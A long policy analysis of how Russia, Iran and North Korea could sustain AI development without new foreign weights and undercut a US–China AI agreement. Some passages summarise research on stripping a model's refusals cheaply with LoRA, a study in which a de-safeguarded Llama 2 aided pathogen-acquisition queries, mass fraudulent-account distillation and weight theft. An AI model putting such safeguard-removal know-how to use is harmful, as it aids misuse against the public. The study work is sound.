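Storing the models already published is cheap. Twenty models of a terabyte each fit on one 30-terabyte hard drive. Running them costs far more. Analysts at MWS Cloud put the average cost of deploying a leading model in Russia at 38.8 million roubles, or about $460,000, in the summer of 2026, up from 13.7 million in 2025, according to CNews. MWS has an interest in a high figure because it sells rented access as an alternative. Still, a ministry in Tehran or Pyongyang would face similar kinds of costs and have more trouble finding the processors.

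A frozen model that translates contracts or sorts complaints well in 2026 will do so just as well in 2031. A model's knowledge of software goes out of date because programming libraries change every few months, though its owner can supply new documentation or continue its pretraining. Its value for hacking probably falls fastest, since defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older one can exploit.

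All three states could use a stockpile of downloaded weights, though Iran and North Korea would get the most from models small enough to run on a few gaming graphics cards. Base models would be the most useful for building something new. OpenAI published GPT-OSS only as finished reasoning models, not as base models, so developers who adapt it have to work around OpenAI's fine-tuning.

Russia would be the first of these states to stop needing the Chinese and American weights already published. On well-known tests, Sber trails the best Chinese open-weight models by 9 to 13 months, so at its present pace it would match the last Chinese release after about a year. But it has kept up that pace with the help of a steady supply of foreign research. Iran and North Korea have no comparable models of their own.

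### Published methods

Methods stay useful longer than weights because developers can apply them again with more data and newer processors. Sber has usually adopted them late. It released GigaChat 3 with multi-head latent attention 18 months after DeepSeek published the method. The gap was 19 months for Gated DeltaNet and 14 for DeepSeek Sparse Attention. If Sber continues at that pace, its engineers could draw improvements from already published papers for at least another year.

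Iran and North Korea could use the methods that need less compute, such as LoRA and replacing tokenisers, as long as they had a base model. They would have little use for the designs of very large networks without the processors to train them.

Published weights provide information about methods. Anyone who downloads a model can count its layers, measure how often its router sends tokens to each expert, and test whether a new kind of attention works on long texts. If releases stopped, methods would therefore spread more slowly, even if every laboratory kept publishing papers.

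### The ability to pretrain

Of the three states, only Russia has shown that it can train a large model from random weights. It would keep its engineers' datasets, training code and experience for as long as those engineers stayed.

The processors would not last as long. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training on 16,384 H100s about 220 times in 54 days, or roughly one fault a year for every 11 processors. A restart fixes many of these faults, but a company that cannot freely order replacements loses some capacity every year, and its remaining processors fall further behind the newest ones. Chip controls already cause this problem, and a halt in published weights would not change it.

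### Distillation from hosted models

A company that stops publishing weights may still sell its model's answers. Suppose a developer wants 500,000 good answers, about as many as T-Bank used for fine-tuning, and collects eight candidates for each at 2,000 tokens apiece. At $1 per million tokens, those 8 billion tokens would cost $8,000. Sber's 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens would cost $5.5 million at the same price, and the provider would be much more likely to notice a purchase that large.

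Providers try to stop outsiders from training on their models' answers, with mixed success. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Russian developers can openly buy access to Chinese services. North Koreans have long used false identities, and Iranians can use intermediaries, so both could collect enough answers to fine-tune a model they already had.

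This source would stay useful longer than the others because the teacher keeps improving, but it is also the easiest to cut off. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and that the company switched them off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restriction on the general-purpose model. After such an order, a developer could still use answers it had already saved, but a student trained on them learns mainly how the teacher responds and is still limited by its own pretraining.

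### Private transfers

A Chinese company could also hand over unpublished weights under a contract, with Beijing's approval. Russia would be the most likely recipient. The AI Alliance, the industry group that runs the MERA tests, lists joint degree programmes first among the areas where work with China has reached concrete projects (*Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI*, 2026). These programmes spread skills, which is a more limited form of cooperation than sharing a frontier model.

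A single transfer of unpublished weights from China could be more useful than years of distillation, but the model would become outdated as quickly as any other that isn't updated, and another transfer would again depend on Beijing. Iran might get a similar transfer through its ties with China. North Korea has less to offer in exchange and would more plausibly steal unpublished weights.

### How long Sber would have to wait

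Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a given result needs about a sixth of the computation a year later. If it takes *C* operations now and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C* / *g*ᵗ

and a developer with a budget of *B* operations can reach it after

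*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g*

years. Take a result that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. With *g* = 6, it needs about 3 × 10²⁴ a year later. Sber used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ for GigaChat 4, so the result would come within its budget after about nine months.

This assumes Sber adopts each new method as soon as somebody invents it. If it adopts them a year late, it has to wait about 21 months.

The answer changes much more if laboratories also stop publishing methods. Even if Sber adopted every published method, it would still need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to achieve the result, four times its compute budget. Any further gain in efficiency would have to come from Russian research. The table shows how long Sber would wait at different rates of progress, assuming it starts from today's best methods and its compute budget stays fixed.

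| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait for a result that now takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Wait for one that now takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times (foreign methods keep arriving) | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 2 times | 2 years | 5.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.5 years | 9.1 years |
| None | Never | Never |

The two middle rates are guesses, since nobody has measured how fast Russian laboratories would improve on their own. The laboratories would probably improve much less than sixfold because they have so few processors to spare for experiments. Part of the sixfold gain may also come from training on the output of stronger models, and Sber would lose that part without access to those models.

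More hardware could make up for missing methods at a scale of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If one company had all the processors that reached Russia through India, it could do that many operations in about 11 weeks, but ten times as many operations would take more than two years.

An Iranian laboratory with 100 A100s could do about 4 × 10²³ operations in a year of continuous training. Even if it got foreign methods immediately, it could not reach the smaller result for about 2.2 years. The wait would probably be longer, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traced most past gains in efficiency to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones.

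### Whether Chinese releases are already narrowing

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories still published their models' code and weights in March 2026. By then, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone.

Some of the strongest models never had their weights published. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, and in November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Other laboratories still publish their best models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

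In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources. The talks covered both open and closed models, and two of the sources said any limits might apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive, which might be kept for domestic use.

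China might stop publishing weights partly for security reasons. Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, alarmed Chinese officials. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego argues in Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that Beijing may come to see similarly capable models as too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

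On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV gave the thresholds for large models as training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict models of any size trained on "important data".

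DeepSeek V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute threshold. The top-ten rule would probably affect open-weight models more than the threshold would, since it applies to the best models regardless of how much compute their developers used. A model would drop out of the top ten as competitors overtook it. If its developer could then publish it freely, the rule would delay Russian users' access to Chinese models by some months.

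However, the draft offers open releases simplified licensing and does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licensing as automatic. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights for open-source release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to the CCTV-linked account. It is unclear whether the simplified procedure would cover a model above the thresholds. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

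The ministry says the wider revision, which covers 40 technologies, does not target any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Its effect on Russia would still depend on how Russians use the models, because the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model on servers abroad, but not when customers reach it through a website, an app or an API. A Russian bank could therefore keep sending requests to a Chinese company's servers, while a Russian cloud provider might need Beijing's approval to host the same model in Moscow. That would push Russian customers towards using models on Chinese companies' servers, the kind of access China can withdraw most easily.

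### Could Russia manage without new foreign models?

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief and chair of the AI Alliance's supervisory board, addressed possible Chinese limits at a conference in Shanghai in July. He expected access to become "more regulated" but did not think Russia would lose it completely. In AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), he says the alliance's members have built their models as "a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers".

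Among these examples, YandexGPT 5 Lite fits that description, but T-Bank's T-pro is derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The AI Alliance (2026) reported that Vedyakhin gave the same examples a day later, when he said that open Russian models spare developers from relying on foreign alternatives. A company that chose T-pro for this reason would still depend on Alibaba for the next base model, unless T-Bank switched to a Russian one.

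His conclusion has better support than the argument he gave. T-Bank could build its next model on one that Sber or Yandex trained from scratch, and GigaChat already performs about as well in everyday Russian as the Chinese models Sber compared it with. With these Russian models, the foreign models already downloaded and the research already published, Russian chatbots, search answers and office tools should be little affected by a cut-off.

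Programming ability would be harder to preserve. GigaChat 4 scores less than half as high as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on long software projects, and Russian companies have only recently gained access to a strong open alternative. Shen reports that users praised Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for daily coding. CNews' *MWS Cloud развернула GLM 5.2 в собственном облаке* (2026) reports that MWS Cloud was running it on its own servers by mid-July. If new weights stopped being published, Russian programmers would still have GLM-5.2, but their foreign competitors would move on to its successors.

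## How a sanctioned state could undercut a US–China agreement, and what could stop it

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be in danger if Russia, Iran or North Korea did something that led Washington or Beijing to abandon it. Whether they could depends as much on what the agreement limits as on what the three states can build. Russia could keep its chatbots, search answers and office tools running without new foreign weights, but that alone would not threaten the agreement.

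### Capability and intent

The word "spoiler" comes from the study of civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) used it for leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Some sign the peace and then cheat, while others stay outside and attack it. Stedman also classified spoilers by their aims. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as its own safety. A greedy spoiler adjusts its demands to the risk, asking for more when the risk is low. A total spoiler wants complete power and will not bargain. Stedman advised mediators to meet a limited spoiler's demand where they could, to hold a greedy one to rules backed by rewards and penalties, and to use force against a total one.

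The definition is too narrow for AI, since a bank could disrupt an agreement by publishing a model's weights. Later researchers widened it. GSDRC's *peace building and spoilers*, a summary of a 2006 article by Edward Newman and Oliver Richmond, covers groups that actively try to hinder, delay or undermine a settlement, by various means and for various motives. Its examples include governments.

Even the wider definition assumes intention, so capability needs a separate test. A state is capable of spoiling the agreement if it can make the United States or China better off outside it, or convince either government that this is so. France probably has more of this capability than Russia, because a model from the French company Mistral beat Sber's GigaChat 4 on one of the tests Sber chose. France has no obvious wish to use that capability, while North Korea may want to spoil an agreement but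 be unable to.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

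The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that they plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

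None of this restricts what a company may train or publish, and neither government seems eager to impose such limits. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Trump administration had flatly rejected calls from American AI companies to slow down, and that China's foreign ministry had pushed back against the same calls. However, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models.

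Any assessment of the three states therefore has to use limits that do not yet exist. One candidate is a cap on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Another is a ban on publishing the weights of models that score above a set level on agreed tests of ability.

### Training past a ceiling

A developer can break a compute ceiling by letting a training run continue past the limit, provided it has enough processors, a large collection of text, working training code and engineers who have trained large models before. A country that never signed the agreement would not have to hide the run. Of the three states, only Russia has trained a large language model with these resources.

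How much that matters depends on the height of the ceiling. The table assumes that one Russian company controls all the processors publicly known to have reached the country, equal to about 10,500 Nvidia H100s, and can connect them efficiently. The Iranian laboratory is hypothetical and has 100 older A100s. The last column gives the approximate cost of renting 10,500 H100s for the length of the Russian run, at $2 per processor-hour.

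| Ceiling (FLOP) | GigaChat 4's training compute | Time for Russia to reach the ceiling | Time for the Iranian laboratory | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4.9 times the ceiling | 4 days | 2.5 years | $1.9 million |
| 10²⁵ | About half | 5.5 weeks | 25 years | $19 million |
| 10²⁶ | About a twentieth | Just over a year | 250 years | $190 million |
| 10²⁷ | About 1/200 | More than 10 years | 2,500 years | $1.9 billion |

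Russia would have exceeded a ceiling of 10²⁴ before the US and China signed the agreement, and could start a larger run the following week. It would need many more processors to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷. A ceiling of 10²⁶ is close to the limit of what Russia could do.

Better training methods complicate this. If they spread freely, members training at the ceiling *K* and an outsider with a smaller budget *B* both become more efficient by the same factor *g* each year, so the members keep a constant lead of

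ln(*K*/*B*) / ln *g*

years. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, and with GigaChat 4's budget for *B*, the lead is about 20 months under a ceiling of 10²⁶ and 5 months under a ceiling of 10²⁵. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ the result is negative. Sber would be about 11 months ahead of any new model that American or Chinese companies could legally train.

Those companies would presumably still own the larger models they had trained before the agreement, so Sber would have to catch up after the ceiling took effect, while its rivals would have promised not to train any more models above it.

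Some proposals would also stop research into better methods. That would slow an outsider that relies on foreign papers, but it would end the members' own progress too.

A training run would be easiest to hide at the lower compute ceilings. Russia's known processors would draw about 15 megawatts, no more than some factories, so they would be hard to identify by satellite. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within six months would take about 220,000 H100s and more than 300 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide.

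The cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers stole in 2025 would just about pay for the largest run in the table, but few cloud companies would rent thousands of processors to a customer they had not properly checked.

### Publishing what the two powers would withhold

A ban on publication is easier to break, because one release is enough and nobody can recall it. The developer needs a model above the permitted level and somewhere to post the files.

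Sber already publishes the weights of its flagship models, so Russia would only have to keep doing so to undercut the agreement. If the ban started at GigaChat 4's level, models whose weights are already in circulation would exceed it. If it started at the level of today's best Chinese open-weight models, Sber might pass it in about a year, judging by its lag on well-known tests. If the two governments banned only models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, as Anthropic's Mythos can, Russia would probably need longer, because its models are weakest on long programming tasks.

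Few people outside Russia download GigaChat, but how much this limits the damage depends on the agreement's purpose. If Washington and Beijing wanted to keep a dangerous ability from criminals, a few dozen downloads could defeat that aim. If they mainly wanted to prevent a commercial race, an unpopular Russian model would do little harm. A popular one would give Alibaba and Moonshot a strong argument for permission to publish again, since they would be losing customers to a company not bound by the agreement.

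A state can also publish weights it did not train. In February 2023 Meta released its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted the weights as a public torrent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, including bribing staff and breaking into data centres. North Korea, whose IT workers already seek jobs at AI companies under false names, could steal and release a far better model than Sber can train.

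North Korea would have little reason to publish a stolen model, because publication would end the model's resale value and warn the victim. Its hackers would more likely use the model themselves or sell copies, and an inspector would have trouble detecting either.

### Changing weights that are already public

All three states can keep the models they have downloaded, remove their safeguards and train them further. Removing safeguards is cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with one processor and less than $200. They used LoRA, which trains a small correction to a model's weights, and the resulting model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

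Removing a model's refusals does not give it new abilities, so this experiment did not show that adding them would be as cheap. DeepSeek's work on its R1 model is better evidence of that. Its engineers used reinforcement learning to train the base version of DeepSeek V3 on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later said R1's additional training cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of what it had said V3 cost to train.

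Further training could make a base model much stronger after an agreement, even if the model was released before it, and that training might barely count towards a compute ceiling. T-Bank's further training of Qwen3 took about one nine-hundredth as many operations as Alibaba's original training. Under European Commission guidelines of 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Negotiators could close this gap by counting the original compute together with the new, but then almost any Russian company that adapted a large Chinese model would be in breach.

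Russia has engineers who can do this kind of reinforcement learning, since Sber used it to train GigaChat 3.5. Iran could do it with smaller models. North Korea is not known to have done any serious fine-tuning of a language model, though it lacks little besides practice.

This method fails when the base model lacks the necessary knowledge. Reinforcement learning improves how a model uses what it has learned, and works poorly on problems the model never solves by chance, because there is nothing to reward. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including plenty of mathematics, but a state that wanted help with an obscure weapons process might find that the publisher had left out the relevant papers. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this defence in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering biological-threat material out of a model's pretraining data. The model resisted relearning it through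 up to 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, though a government with its own collection of papers could train for longer.

### A haven for foreign developers

An agreement would leave some American and Chinese engineers with skills they could no longer use at home. A sanctioned state could invite them to work there, or accept a copy of a model their company had promised to delete.

Something similar happened when China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021 and miners moved their machines abroad. By that August, Kazakhstan had about 18% of the world's mining power and Russia 11%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The centre's later figures showed a fifth of the world's mining was still in China, apparently in secret.

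Moskva 24's *Путин: у России есть электроэнергия для развития ИИ* (2026) reports that Putin said in Shenzhen that Russia had the electricity to develop AI. Cryptocurrency miners could bring machines that they already owned and that were not under export controls, but an AI company would have to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors or compete with Sber for those already in Russia. Its staff would risk prosecution at home, and its investors would risk sanctions.

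A data centre in Russia might not be safe either. On 9 October 2026, Vedomosti reported that a drone attack had damaged Yandex's data centre in Kaluga. Iran is a worse choice after the April strike on Sharif University's computing centre, and North Korea lacks the processors and the freedom of movement that foreign engineers would expect.

Transferring finished weights avoids most of these problems, because running a model takes far fewer processors than training one. If a Chinese company secretly gave its unpublished weights to a Russian partner, the transfer would leave almost no physical trace. American inspectors would probably learn of it only from a defector, an intercepted message or a sudden improvement in a Russian model.

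### Would Russia want to spoil an agreement?

Sber has said that it publishes its models partly to gain influence. In October 2026 Anton Frolov, who heads its work on generative AI, called open source a "tool of influence" over the foundations of AI worldwide, according to Vesti's *В Сбербанке оценили влияние политики открытости при создании ИИ-моделей* (2026). He compared the difficulty of building a foundation model to that of a nuclear or space programme, and said engineers could inspect GigaChat to check that it was fully Russian.

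Frolov was talking about customers and prestige, not about breaking other countries' agreements. However, a US–China ban would make that influence much easier to win. Anyone choosing a free model now can pick a stronger one than Sber's from Moonshot or DeepSeek. If those companies stopped publishing, Sber could become one of the leading suppliers of new open weights within a year or two, even if it improved no faster than it does now. Russia fits Stedman's description of a greedy spoiler well, because its temptation to undercut the agreement would grow with the gap that others left.

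Russia's diplomacy has been most obstructive on military AI. In December 2024, only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported. Later that month, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a resolution on AI in the military domain. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and prefers to discuss them in a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, where it can block a text.

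Russia has been more accommodating on civilian AI. It joined the consensus on two UN General Assembly resolutions in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, and did not oppose creating a UN scientific panel on AI in 2025. That July, Russia and Iran, as BRICS members, endorsed a leaders' statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance and encouraged open-source development. Britain had not invited Russia to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks. Russian officials have thus tended to accept texts they helped negotiate and to distrust forums that exclude them.

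Putin said that he, Trump and Xi had discussed threats from AI at their Shenzhen summit, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026). RT reported that he offered the same day to share Russian AI expertise with Asia-Pacific partners. He also said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's joint declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

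Russia has good reasons to tolerate limits. A ceiling of 10²⁶ would barely restrict Russia, which can only just reach that level, and would hold back countries that are otherwise pulling ahead of it. Russian banks and ministries are as vulnerable as anyone's to a freely available model that breaks into computers. A place in the agreement alongside the United States and China would also give Putin the status he has long sought. But a ceiling of 10²⁴ would force Sber to abandon its main line of models and accept inspectors in its data centres, and Russia would almost certainly refuse.

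Iran has less to publish and more reason to distrust any deal. It signed the nuclear agreement of 2015, the United States withdrew in 2018, and American and Israeli aircraft have since bombed Iran. In 2024, Ali Khamenei warned against an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iran would probably keep using whatever models it could download. North Korea has so far used AI mostly to earn money and steal secrets, and it could keep doing both whether or not an agreement survived.

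### How many countries have to take part?

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and mass computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They thought this gave the two countries a narrow window in which to set rules, with a global order to follow later. On the practical side, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains that advanced processors are easier to control than data or ideas because they are physical objects, a few companies make them, and large numbers of them are hard to hide.

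Kissinger and Allison's two-power view still holds for the very best models. But an agreement might have to limit models well below that level, where Sber and Mistral can already compete. As training gets cheaper, more countries will join them every year. The strongest argument for the two-power view is that these newcomers depend on processors and published methods that come mostly from America, China and their suppliers. America and China could slow all of them by acting together, though they could not take back what the newcomers already have.

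Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman took nearly the opposite view in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They argued that global AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology, so it can't have gaps anywhere. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that addresses a similar concern, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and act against outsiders who put the agreement at risk.

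Russia's case shows why the agreement needs almost every country to join. GigaChat 4 took nearly five times the permitted compute, and Russia's known processors could form more than 650 clusters, each just small enough to avoid monitoring. Supporters would argue that a high compute limit is useless if better methods soon make 10²⁵ operations as dangerous as 10²⁷ are today. If they are right about how little compute superintelligence would take, the agreement must include Russia.

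Critics of waiting for every country to join usually object that it gives the least willing country a veto. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 offers some support for this objection. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, while France and China refused to sign. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty survived because a few dozen foreign tests did not threaten the superpowers' lead. This precedent is reassuring for an agreement that sets a high compute ceiling, but less so for one that bans publishing models, because anyone can obtain a published model, whereas France's bomb did not give every other country the same weapon.

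Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed something between these positions in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They would have governments track AI chips much as they track fissile material and guard model weights against theft, to keep both from terrorists and other rogue actors. To deter each other from seizing a decisive lead, rival great powers would threaten to sabotage the projects needed to gain one. This does not require Russia's signature, but governments would need to know where the chips are, which the shipments to Russia through India show to be difficult. Threatening a nuclear power with sabotage is also much riskier than threatening Iran.

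Others worry less about new developers than about models already in circulation. Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues (2023) gave participants in an experiment a copy of Llama 2 with its safeguards removed and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Some got nearly all the information they needed. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to acquire such pathogens, however well the publisher had safeguarded the models. On this view, a compute agreement would come too late if people already had copies of strong open models released over several years.

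Critics replied that the experiment had no comparison group using an ordinary web search, so it could not measure how much the model had added. A broader reply is that the public models of 2026 are a fixed set that defenders can study, and their danger should fall as companies fix the flaws those models can find, whereas whoever trains a stronger model next year can do things nobody has prepared for. The R1 result weakens this reply somewhat, because it shows that further training can get much more out of an old base model. For Iran and North Korea, which cannot build their own models, the public ones matter most. For Russia, new models would matter more as the old ones aged.

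### Chips and Chinese pressure

Restricting the supply of processors is the best way to restrain a sanctioned state, and a US–China agreement would make it more effective. Russian companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips can now hope to get Huawei's. If China promised to limit AI, it would have its own reasons to keep Huawei's chips from anyone likely to break the limit. Russia could not easily make replacements, because its chip factories are about two decades behind. Tighter supply would be roughly enough to hold Russian developers below a training limit of 10²⁶ operations, but it could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ because it would not affect processors already in Russia.

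China has other ways to put pressure on Russia. According to Reuters, Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and sanctions bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West. Beijing could restrict payments, components and access to hosted models. It could also ask Sber not to publish a particular model, which would require no sacrifice from China and embarrass nobody if both sides kept the request private.

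North Korea's nuclear programme suggests the limits of such pressure. China supplied most of North Korea's fuel and reportedly stopped an oil pipeline for three days in early 2003, shortly before the North joined talks in Beijing. China also voted for every round of UN sanctions from 2006 to 2017, and in 2018, after the last round, North Korea's recorded exports to China fell by almost 90%. Yet the North carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and gave up none of its weapons, because China wanted it to disarm but wanted even more to prevent its collapse.

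Beijing would face a similar choice over Moscow. It might press Russia hard to prevent a model that China itself feared, but it is unlikely to endanger its main strategic partner over a breach that worried only Washington. Pressure would also work better before a release than after it, because Sber could not recall the weights once they were published, whereas North Korea could have dismantled its bombs.

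More encouragingly, no other member has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built a bomb. An agreement can survive one state's defiance, provided the other members still feel safer inside it. Japan and South Korea, for example, had an American promise of protection. A US–China agreement would need some equivalent, such as shared defences against cyberattacks, so that one dangerous Russian model did not restart the race between the two powers.

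### Removing files and adding sanctions

A US order for Hugging Face to delete Sber's models and every copy of them would deter companies and casual users. Anyone determined could still get the models from Russian or Chinese hosting sites, or through torrents, which Mistral used to release a model in December 2023. China's cooperation would also help, because Alibaba runs ModelScope, the largest Chinese alternative to Hugging Face. Removal could protect companies that had complied by keeping a banned model out of ordinary products, but it would do almost nothing to stop a hacking group.

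More direct sanctions on Sber would add little pressure. In October, Trump waived the Graham Act's penalties on foreign companies that deal with the bank. Those penalties are Washington's strongest unused measure, and it could threaten to impose them. It could also offer relief from existing sanctions, which may influence a state already under sanctions more than a threat would.

### Bringing Russia in

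A limited or greedy spoiler may stop if it gets a share of the benefits, so including sanctioned states in the agreement should be seriously considered. The article that GSDRC summarises found that imposed or badly designed peace processes can themselves encourage spoiling. An agreement written by the US and China that all other states had to obey would fit that description. It would also conflict with China's stated position. China's foreign ministry stresses the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), and in November it objected to closed and exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026).

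Russia would want something in return for joining the agreement, most likely sanctions relief or processors. Giving it processors would be unwise, because they would make Russia a more capable developer and so more dangerous if it later left. Relief for Sber's ordinary banking business would be safer, because the United States could withdraw it.

Joining the agreement would not guarantee Russia's continued support for it. Russia voted for the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea up to 2017 and supported the panel of experts that the council created in 2009 to investigate violations. After invading Ukraine, it began buying North Korean shells and missiles in violation of those sanctions. On 28 March 2024 it vetoed the panel's renewal, with 13 of the council's 15 members voting in favour and China abstaining.

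The sanctions remained in force because they have no expiry date and Russia could not repeal them alone. The panel, however, needed a new mandate every year, so a single veto was enough to end it. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China takes part. If the United States and China left the monitoring of an AI agreement to a body whose mandate the Security Council had to renew, Russia could end that body with a veto, whether or not it had signed the agreement.
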